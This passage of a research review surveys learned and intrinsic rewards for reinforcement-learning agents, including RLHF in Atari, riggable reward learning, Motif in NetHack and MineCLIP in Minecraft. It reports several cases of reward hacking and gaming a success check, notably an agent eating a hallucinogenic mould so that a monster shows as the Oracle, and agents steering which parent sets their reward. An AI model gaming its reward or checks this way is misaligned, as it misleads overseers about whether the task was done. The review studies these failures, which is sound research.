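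The designer saves time and can revise the reward with little effort. Matthews and colleagues first gave 1 point for every achievement in the full Craftax. Their agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out, so the researchers raised the value of harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8 points. With a good world model, a designer could test such changes in imagination and see the resulting behaviour before any agent acted on them in the real environment.

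Exploration also affects which tasks the agent will be ready for. Keller and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. After exploring, an agent trained on RND could open the microwave every time. No intrinsic reward prepared an agent to open the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%. A designer who specified the task afterwards would not have chosen which tasks were easy for the agent and which were out of reach.

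A task reward added later also doesn't apply to what the agent does while exploring. In Crafter, a careless agent can only lose a game, but a robot could break a microwave while learning how it works, before any reward penalizes the damage.

Agents built on language models can store what they learn from exploration as text, which people can inspect. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), AI coding assistants spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task, though most had instructions describing them as curious and easily bored. The experiment involved no reward training, and the agents kept what they learned in text files. When the researchers later set four goals, such as building the tallest possible tower, the experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Deleting the notes on a technique hurt performance on the goal that required it,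 while deleting a false belief improved results. People can read and correct such notes before they specify a task, which is much harder to do with the weights of a world model.

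## Rewards learned from people or scores, then used alone

Designers who want a particular result can fit a reward to an outside signal, such as a game score or people's judgements, instead of rewarding surprise or novelty. They then train the agent on the fitted reward alone, so the agent pursues whatever that reward captured, including its errors.

### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

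Instead of pursuing reproductive success directly, animals seek food, warmth and new places, probably because ancestors that enjoyed these things left more offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) stated this idea mathematically as the optimal reward problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

The designer starts with a measure of success, called fitness, which scores everything an agent does in its lifetime. The designer also has a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments the agent might face. The optimal reward is the candidate r that maximises

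average of F(h)

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which an agent learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The designer uses F only to rank the candidate reward functions, and the agent never learns from it.

One candidate is fitness itself, with the agent rewarded whenever it rises. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in a fuller account, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that the optimal reward can never do worse than this candidate, since the designer could always choose it. Another reward can do better because agents are limited. An agent with one short lifetime may need a reward for the steps that lead to fitness, whereas an agent with endless experience could work out those steps for itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the same case for giving a limited agent goals of its own in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent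 Boundedness*.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a food-and-water grid much like the one in Booth and colleagues' later study, where a thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing. Of 3,240 candidate rewards, this one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

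The agent is hungry most of the time, and while hungry it loses an extra 0.04 of reward per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

In another test, the agent could open boxes, but food appeared in them only in the second half of its life. The best reward penalized a half-open box less than a closed one, at −0.01 instead of −0.05 per step. The agent therefore spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and had already learned to open them when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and that rewards differ in how directly they relate to fitness.

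That relationship holds only for the environments the designer had in mind. The same reward would keep an agent opening boxes in a world where they never contained food. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) also asks where objectives come from, but looks for an objective defined by the agent's own features, such as its expected prediction error, without an external task.

### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

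Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which is impractical if the reward is a neural network. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to improve a reward in small steps while the agent learns. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a reward network with a memory over many lifetimes, each of which was a complete training run:

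1. The system draws a task at random and creates an agent with a random policy.
2. The agent plays. At each step, the reward network reads the agent's whole history, including past scores, and outputs a reward.
3. The agent updates its policy to increase the sum of these learned rewards within an episode.
4. After five policy updates, the system calculates how a small change to the reward network would have changed the policy, and how the changed policy would have affected the score. It then adjusts the network to increase the score over the whole lifetime.
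5. At the end of the lifetime, the system discards the policy and keeps the reward network for the next agent.

Step 4 uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose the policy is a single number θ, the reward network is a single number η, and an update changes θ to θ + 0.1η. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of θ, it rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for each unit of η, so the system increases η. Tracing this effect through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so the system traces it through five and uses another network to estimate the score the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime.

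One of the tests shows why the score has to cover a whole lifetime. The agent lives for 50 episodes and can collect one of three objects in each. Object A has a value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The values are random but stay the same throughout a lifetime. C is the best choice for a single episode because it is worth 0.25 on average, while A is worth 0. Without discounting, always choosing C yields an average of 12.5 over the lifetime. An agent that tries A and C once each, then keeps to the better one, can expect about 0.40 in each remaining episode, or about 19 in total. New agents trained on the learned reward learned to follow almost exactly this strategy.

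The learned reward can also stop encouraging exploration once exploration is no longer useful. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, it rewarded visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then rewarded returning there. Standard curiosity and novelty bonuses kept drawing agents away from the goal. In a task where two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap. This made the agent's behaviour less fixed, so the agent adapted faster.

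Zheng and colleagues also gave the learned reward to agents with reversed controls, extra diagonal moves, or a different learning algorithm. The reward worked for all of them because it depended on where the agent went, not on which actions it took. Policies carried over from earlier lifetimes did badly when the controls were reversed, although one such method learned faster than the reward-based agents when the controls stayed the same.

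The agent's policy never trains on the score, but the score still affects it indirectly through the reward network, which takes past scores as input. Without them, the network could not determine whether A or C was the better object. Performance dropped when the researchers restricted the network to the current step. If the agent lost access to the score after training, the network would probably guide it much less well. The method is therefore a borderline case of intrinsic-only training. All the tests used small grids.

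### Atari from human comparisons

Many tasks have no score from which to learn a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned a reward from people's judgements instead. Their agents are now mainly of historical interest, but developers later used the same basic method to train language models on human ratings.

People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's output while people continued to compare new clips. If the model's rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

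exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. Chess ratings similarly turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

The researchers covered the score on the screen and hid the end-of-episode signal, so the agent's only explicit guidance came from the comparisons. The contractors who made the comparisons first played each game for five minutes, then followed a short written guide to what the designers wanted. For Seaquest, the instructions were to favour shooting fish and enemy submarines and picking up divers, and to penalise running out of air.

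The agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games from 5,500 comparisons, which took people about five hours. Human choices usually worked about as well as automatic choices based on the hidden score, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human choices worked better than training on the score with the same algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely scores because it rarely overtakes a car, but people also rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking.

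Comparisons can also specify behaviour that nobody has written a reward for. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. They had no score for checking the result, so they relied on video.

### Freezing the reward model

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons before the agent began to train. The reward model then learned only from early, unskilled play and captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Burda and colleagues' agents, which were rewarded for surprise, also played very long rallies, so similar behaviour can come from different faults in the reward.

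Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied frozen reward models in nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated expert players and then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

The new agents learned from a finished reward model, while the originals had learned from one that was still changing. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those games, the predicted reward rose during training while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviours that the model overrated.

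Part of the problem is that a choice between two clips carries little information. It does not identify the moment that made one clip better, so the reward model may give reward at slightly the wrong time. If it rewarded being close to a key, for example, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly without picking the key up. A choice also does not show how much better one clip is. The recorded choice is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

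If people keep comparing clips during training, they can mark down reward hacking once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models and concluded that live human feedback prevents it effectively in Atari games. However, the frozen models apparently came from runs in which a program chose between clips using the game score. Play that merely looks good does not affect such choices, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well people would catch reward hacking.

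Continued feedback also does not help if people reward the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judges penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain reward by deliberately dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Judges also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

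People also chose the wrong clip by mistake in about 5% to 10% of comparisons. These errors mattered little in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

### After the caregiver leaves

Feedback eventually stops unless a language model takes over the judging from people. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies what happens next, using a child and a caregiver as its model. The learner moves around a small grid, and the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

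Once the caregiver leaves, an ordinary agent soon stops going to the square. This is correct given its reward, because moving is penalized and reaching the square no longer earns anything. Another agent recorded the caregiver's rewards and trained a network to predict them. When the caregiver left, this network supplied the missing reward, and the agent reached the square as often as before. This is not strictly intrinsic-only training, because the penalty for moving remained, but the agent's own network was its only source of reward for reaching the square.

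The internal reward also helped the agent learn in harder grids. Agents trained with one obstacle then faced five, without the caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than those that stopped learning, and almost as well as agents that the caregiver still rewarded. This is probably because recognising success is easier than planning a route. Arriving at a green square looks much the same however many obstacles there are, so this was a fairly easy test of the reward network.

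The same method preserved helpful behaviour in another version, where the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. The second player could reach it only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver might more naturally reward the agent for moving the boulder. The agent would then have learned to value moving boulders, whether or not it helped anyone.

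The method failed when the reward network had learned from only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the internal reward rose while the agent reached fewer goals, because the agent had learned to go round in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. The agent could not detect the problem from its own reward. The researchers found it because they were still counting how often the agent reached the square.

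Each doubling of the feedback data cut the reward network's average error roughly tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the caregiver should leave when the benefit of one more reward falls below its cost. That benefit is hard to estimate because a network with a low average error can still be badly wrong in a few situations, and an agent that maximises the network's output is likely to end up in them.

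### An agent that influences its own reward

If the reward model keeps learning, the agent's behaviour can affect what the model learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, gives the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which career the child will value. Banking is easier in this example, so success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

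Suppose the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who plans ahead will ask the mother, because her answer leads to the easier goal. The child would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1 under either goal, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child learns nothing by asking and accepts a guaranteed loss to get the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward it will end up with. To test for this, one calculates the average learned reward

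Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R

where π is the agent's policy, h a possible history, R a possible reward function, and the sum covers all histories and reward functions. If the result is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable.

This condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

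A stricter condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible state of the world, and the agent's history is only evidence about which state is real. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one just reveals a fact.

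Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They treated the mother's answer as the correct reward. One agent's reward depended on the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and stayed an even mix of the two rewards if it asked neither. A comparison agent's reward depended on what the mother would say if asked, regardless of what the agent did.

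| Parents' answers | What the first agent did | Its correct reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Went to ask the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked neither and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the first agent gained by not asking. If it didn't ask, it counted the money at half its full value, so by its own measure it earned ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

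As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had not interfered, as the comparison agent illustrates. For example, an instruction might refer to the reward that people would have written down if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the paper the reward is written on, but gains nothing by it. However, designers have to settle much more in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues think that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

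### Frozen or updated

The evidence against freezing a learned reward is stronger than the evidence against updating it. Frozen reward models failed in ordinary training, in three of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues tested and in Pong in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Armstrong and colleagues describe agents manipulating an updated reward, but they designed their tiny grids to produce this behavior, and the agents could learn how each answer would change their reward.

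The Atari agents had much less incentive to manipulate people. Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time and trained the agent on the model's current output. This procedure did not reward the agent for causing a favourable update later. For agents like these, continued feedback is the better choice. The case for it weakens if an agent can predict how people will judge its behaviour and plan across several updates, because the agent could then influence how its reward is corrected.

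Updating the reward in stages reduces this risk. The designers can hold the reward constant while the agent trains, then pause and compare randomly chosen clips of its behaviour, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Some risk remains because the agent still produces the behaviour in the clips, even though it doesn't choose them.

Once the feedback ends, the last reward model is frozen. The designers can then stop training the policy too, which prevents it from finding new ways to exploit the model. But the agent could no longer adapt, and in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's test with five obstacles, the agents that stopped learning did worse.

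## Rewards from pretrained models: NetHack and Minecraft

Human comparisons are slow to collect. A language model can make far more of them, as long as it has text descriptions of the game's events. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model make half a million comparisons, built a reward for NetHack from them, and trained some agents on that reward alone.

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game. The player explores, fights monsters, collects gold and equipment, and descends through increasingly dangerous levels. The game suits a language model because about 10% to 20% of its screens include a short message, such as "The door opens."

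### From messages to a reward

The method, also called Motif, has three phases:

1. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads pairs of messages from recorded games. It first writes out what it knows about NetHack and what each message implies. Then it picks the message that suggests more progress, or neither.
2. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each message a number that fits those choices.
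3. An agent plays NetHack and trains on the reward model's output. The reward model stays fixed during this phase.

The second phase uses the same formula as reward models trained on human comparisons. It turns the numbers for two messages, r₁ and r₂, into P, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers the first. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs. The loss for one pair is

- −ln P if Llama 2 chose the first message;
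- −ln(1 − P) if it chose the second;
- −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P) if it chose neither.

Suppose r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 0, so that P is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if Llama 2 chose the first message and 2.13 if it chose the second. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, which would drop to its minimum of 0.69 if r₁ and r₂ were equal.

Klissarov and colleagues then rescale the numbers to an average of zero and adjust them before the agent sees them:

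reward = r ÷ N³ if r ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is the median, and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold is meant to remove noise from Llama 2's mistakes, but it also removes nearly all penalties. For example, a message about kicking the pet kitten ranks near the bottom, but the agent gets zero reward for it, the same as for a dull message.

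Dividing by N³ stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. A message that gives a reward of 1 the first time gives 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so its total for the episode never exceeds about 1.2. When the researchers removed the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about weapons and armour, which makes sense for a human player, but the agent had no actions for using such objects, so it kept pursuing something it could not do.

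### Higher scores without training on the score

The agent trained on Motif's reward alone scored more points than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both scored higher still. Earlier intrinsic rewards, including the novelty reward RND, gave little or no improvement on this task even when the researchers added them to the score.

The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, because new levels and the gold in them bring points, and met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. This may be partly because Motif's rewards are mostly positive and stop at death, which favours a longer life.

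NetHack gives the player a pet that helps fight monsters. The agent trained on the game's score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet later kills monsters that the agent could have killed for points. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed its pet in 33.4% of games on average, with large variation. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward captures human intuition, since most people would spare the pet. However, a third of games is still a high rate for an agent that was not rewarded for points.

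Klissarov and colleagues explain that an agent trained on Motif's reward can outscore one trained on the game score because Llama 2 favours events that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door or finding a hidden passage. The agent is rewarded as soon as it opens a door, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that doors lead to points. Singh and colleagues had found the same advantage in rewarding a limited agent for useful steps. A version of Motif that gave every message the same value was not competitive, so the preferences did matter.

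### The score in the data and the prompt

The agent never trained on the score, but the score affected its reward in two ways.

The messages that Llama 2 compared came from agents trained on the game's score, so they described the kinds of events that agents meet when they are looking for points. Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent on the score ten times, for a billion steps each, and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. The agents didn't have to play well, since the results got only slightly worse when the researchers dropped all pairs with a message from a game above 700 points. With a limit of 400 points the method failed, possibly because only some tens of thousands of pairs remained.

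The prompt also described good play, asking Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The researchers later measured each of these.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested a prompt without that sentence, which they call the zero-knowledge prompt. The agent still performed well, but clearly less well than with the hints. The name is slightly misleading, because the prompt still told Llama 2 to judge "good gameplaying and progress in the NetHack game". Llama 2 could also describe NetHack's goal correctly when the researchers asked, while an older model, FLAN-T5, called the game a first-person shooter. The shorter prompt therefore leaves out the designers' hints but relies on what people have written about NetHack on the internet.

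A sentence in the prompt can also change what the agent pursues. With instructions to prefer gold, the agent collected 106% more of it than with the zero-knowledge prompt. Instructions to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and instructions to prefer going down led to 17% more descents. As a side effect of their wording, the combat instructions also raised the reward for the message that asks the player to confirm an attack on the little dog, which is a pet.

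Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed the first of the two influences in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. They point out that Motif's data required a billion extra steps and a working score, which a task without a reward would not have. In their system, ONI, the agent starts with no recorded games. While it plays, a newer Llama model on a separate computer labels some of the agent's messages as helpful or unhelpful, and the reward model learns from these labels during the same run.

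The language model is much slower than the game, so it labelled only about 810,000 messages while the agent took two billion steps. Those labels were still enough for the main version of ONI to beat Motif on three of four measures (experience level, dungeon level, gold and number of places explored) when both were trained without any task reward. A version with no reward model, which looked up each message in a table of labels, did nearly as well, probably because the same few good messages keep appearing early in the game.

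A third version of ONI compared pairs of messages, as Motif does, and failed completely when the researchers removed duplicate messages before the comparisons. They suspect that the reward model was then trained on too few examples of the most common messages. The blank message, for example, appears so often that an error in its reward constantly affects the agent.

ONI's prompt contains more of the task than Motif's did. It repeats the sentence about score, monsters, gold and stairs, which also appears in the prompts of *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). It then adds examples that label killing a goblin, hearing someone count money and picking up five gold pieces as helpful, and a closed door as not helpful. An agent that collects gold under this reward is following an instruction, even though it never receives the game score.

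### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also tested Motif on a much harder task: reaching the Oracle, a character who lives in one branch of the dungeon, more than five levels down. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing for anything else. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the task reward plus Motif's reward succeeded in about 30% of games.

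When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. It survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mould, one of the game's hundreds of monsters.
2. It kills the mould and eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen.
3. While it hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other characters. The agent finds a monster and refrains from attacking it, even if the monster attacks.
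4. If the agent survives for long enough, the monster eventually appears as the Oracle. The program that runs the task detects the Oracle's symbol next to the agent and records a success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where an agent behaves acceptably when trained on either of two rewards alone but becomes misaligned when trained on their sum.

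The agent's choice is unsurprising given the relative size of the two rewards. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1. Reaching the Oracle, or appearing to, therefore earned 500, as much as 5,000 new messages with a value of 1 each. Under Motif's reward alone, the agent would have little reason to stand beside a monster without attacking it, because killing monsters produces some of the most valuable messages.

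### Does adding the task reward make an agent safer?

A designer who worries about an agent trained only on a language model's opinions might add the task's own reward as a safeguard. A short argument seems to support this. Let I be the average return from the intrinsic reward and R the average return from the task reward. Policy A is the best policy for I, and policy B is the best for I + wR, where w is a positive weight. Because B is best for the sum,

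I(B) + wR(B) ≥ I(A) + wR(A)

A is best for I alone, so I(A) ≥ I(B). Together, the two inequalities give R(B) ≥ R(A). Adding the task reward to training therefore can't reduce how much of it the agent collects, provided training finds the best policy in both cases.

The argument covers only the task reward R, which can differ from the true objective. In the Oracle task, R rewarded the agent when the Oracle's symbol was on a nearby square, but the designers wanted the agent to travel to the Oracle. Adding R to the intrinsic reward did increase the R that the agent earned, but the agent stayed on the first level. So the safeguard works only as far as R is correct for what an agent trained on both rewards is able to do. An agent too weak to survive thousands of turns could never have revealed this fault in R.

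This suggests that the check was wrong from the start and that Motif's reward gave agents the survival skills they needed to exploit the check, which is a less mysterious explanation than "misalignment by composition". Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, also suggest that stronger exploration exposed the flaw. The task reward looked harmless on its own mainly because the agents trained on it achieved nothing. If so, good behaviour by a weak agent is poor evidence that a reward is safe to combine with anything that makes the agent more capable.

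Klissarov and colleagues confirmed that the check was a large part of the problem by changing the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often, and an agent trained on Motif's reward alone did slightly better than the comparison methods. The original result had looked like a breakthrough from the success rate alone, but the task was easy to fix once someone had watched the agent play.

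### A reworded prompt

The researchers also removed the behaviour without changing the check, by slightly rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show "improvement" instead of "progress". Agents trained on the resulting reward plus the task reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

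The change in wording altered some of Llama 2's preferences, which changed the reward model and therefore which success the agent came across first. The two prompts led to similar results on the ordinary score task, so a designer who had compared them only there would have concluded that the wording didn't matter.

The hallucination trick still gave a reward of 500 with the second prompt, so an agent could still have found it, and the prompt's wording doesn't explain why it didn't. So the second prompt isn't a reliable fix. The experiment shows that reading the prompt isn't enough to predict the agent's behaviour. People could reasonably approve both versions, but only one led to an agent that did the task.

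A better language model doesn't obviously help. With the original prompt, rewards from the largest Llama 2 model led to success on the Oracle task much more consistently than rewards from two smaller ones. But the success rate counted hallucinated Oracles, so better judgements about NetHack may only have made the agent better at hallucinating one.

### Matching Minecraft play to a sentence

Unlike NetHack, Minecraft describes few of its events in text, so a reward for it has to work from images. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced MineCLIP, the network that scores how well a few frames match a written goal. They collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube and trained MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. Training raises the similarity score between a clip and its own narration and lowers the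 score for mismatched pairs.

During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the goal. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses a formula that shows how such a match becomes a reward. The goal competes with 31 descriptions of other tasks, and p is the probability that the goal is the best match of the 32:

reward = max(p − 1/32, 0)

A network that guessed at random would give p = 1/32 and no reward. If p is 0.5, the reward is about 0.47.

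Fan and colleagues trained agents on 12 tasks, but only four count as intrinsic-only training. In the other eight, such as milking a cow or fighting a zombie, the simulator could detect success, and the agents received a reward for it in addition to MineCLIP's. On average, this combined reward worked about as well on these eight tasks as hand-written rewards, but the results varied by task. Agents trained with the combined reward succeeded at hunting a cow in 83.5% of episodes, against 48.3% with the hand-written reward, and at shearing a sheep in 12.1%, against 52.3%.

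For the remaining four tasks, which Fan and colleagues call creative, the simulator had no test for success. MineCLIP's output was the only reward, and the same output was used to measure success, with an episode counted as a success if the output was above a threshold.

The researchers had two versions of MineCLIP. One takes the order of the frames into account, and the other simply averages them. They trained agents on each and used the first as the judge in both cases:

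| Task | Success, trained on the judge | Success, trained on the averaging version | Judge's agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4% | 89.8% | 98.7 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4% | 54.3% | 100.0 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6% | 88.1% | 99.4 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6% | 98.8% | 97.4 |

### When the reward model is also the judge

The last column is the main evidence that MineCLIP's labels can be trusted. For each task, people picked out 100 successful and 100 failed recordings, and Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's labels with theirs. The F1 score drops with both missed successes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. A score of 97.4 corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 recordings.

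That agreement is very good, but it was measured on recordings that people chose. An agent trained on MineCLIP's output produces a different kind of recording, because training favors whatever MineCLIP rates highly. Suppose MineCLIP wrongly classifies one unusual kind of failure as success, and that failure makes up 1% of the test recordings. The error would barely affect F1, but an agent that discovers the failure could repeat it in every episode. The measured success rate would then be 100% when the true rate was zero.

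The table doesn't show that this happened. If exploiting the judge were the main effect, agents trained on the judge should have done best, but other agents did better in three of the four tasks. However, this comparison is weak evidence because results varied widely between runs, by around 40 percentage points in some cases. The averaging version isn't an independent check either, since both versions learned from the same videos and share most of their design.

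In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained on MineCLIP's reward for "dig a hole" tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. An agent trained on a different visual reward stood in the hole and kept digging. The paper treats both behaviors as reasonable readings of the instruction, which is fair because "dig a hole" doesn't specify a depth. But a success rate of 91.6% could then come mostly from agents that dig a shallow hole and look at it.

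*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) shows how hard it is to compare reward models when a task has no success test. The paper introduces a rival to MineCLIP and, for the task of digging a hole, rates the agents by MineCLIP's reward. The agent trained on MineCLIP got the higher rating, as the paper predicted. Because that agent was trained on the same reward used to rate it, the result doesn't show which agent digs better.

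One defence is to reward only improvement. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), agents get MineCLIP's reward only when the match reaches a new high for the episode, so they soon stop earning reward by standing and looking. They also get 1 point for obtaining the target item, which brings back the environment reward. For tasks without such a test, a person's judgement of a sample of the trained agent's episodes would be more convincing than MineCLIP's. Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's judgements with people's, but on a separate set of recordings.

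### Rewarding the wrong thing is worse than missing the right one

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested how well rewards of this kind hold up in harder games. Their agents received the environment's reward as well, but it was rare, so the extra reward had a strong influence. Two of the extra rewards measured how well the agent's behaviour matched written instructions. A third, called DEIR, was an ordinary novelty reward. These are the scores, where higher is better:

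| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Match with instructions, current frame only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Match with instructions, recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

In all three games, the agents did worse with either instruction-based reward than with no extra reward. The main cause was false positives, meaning reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the instruction was to take the key and leave the room, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs.

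Huang and colleagues found some of the reasons by altering the tests. The match scores stayed high when they swapped the order of two instructions, cut out half of the behaviour, or added "do not" to an instruction. A network like that can't distinguish switching off a machine before repairing it from switching it off afterwards.

The researchers compared the two kinds of error directly by building a perfect reward and then damaging it. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards. In the other they kept them all and added small false ones at random places. The false rewards did more harm because they gave the agent a reason to go somewhere useless, whereas a missing reward left it to find the next one by itself.

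Their remedy resembles Motif's two adjustments. The agent gets a single reward for each instruction, only if the match exceeds a strict threshold, and less if that instruction seems to be fulfilled suspiciously often:

reward = max(b − q, 0)

Here b is 1 if the match passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and q is how often the instruction passed in the previous round of training. An instruction that passed 30% of the time can earn at most 0.7. This helped considerably in Minigrid and somewhat in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered scores in Crafter unless the researchers also added the novelty reward.

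Newer models still make the same kind of mistake. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model judges from video whether a robot succeeded. Its plain yes-or-no answers included too many false successes. The researchers reduced these by accepting a yes only when the model gave it a probability above 80%. They checked this against their own hand labels, though on only 40 videos.

### Asking what is interesting

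Most of these systems tell the pretrained model what the task is. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, instead showed GPT-4 pairs of images from a game or a simulated robot desk and asked which was more interesting. They then trained a reward model on the answers, as in Motif. The images came from an agent that explored with Plan2Explore's reward, which is high where several predictive networks disagree, so no task score influenced the data.

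In one test, the agent had to find a key in a maze of rooms and use it to open a chest. GPT-4's preferences produced a sensible reward that rose when the agent approached the key and rose again when it stood at the chest with the key. But an agent trained on this reward alone often stayed beside the chest without opening it.

Opening the chest ended the episode, so the agent would have given up the reward it could still earn by waiting. GPT-4 had correctly judged that an agent with a key at a chest is in an interesting position, but adding up that judgement over many steps rewarded the agent for staying there. A similar problem arose in the small grids where experts had scored each situation by how good it looked.

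Sancaktar and colleagues therefore combined the interest reward with Plan2Explore's:

reward = interest + β × disagreement

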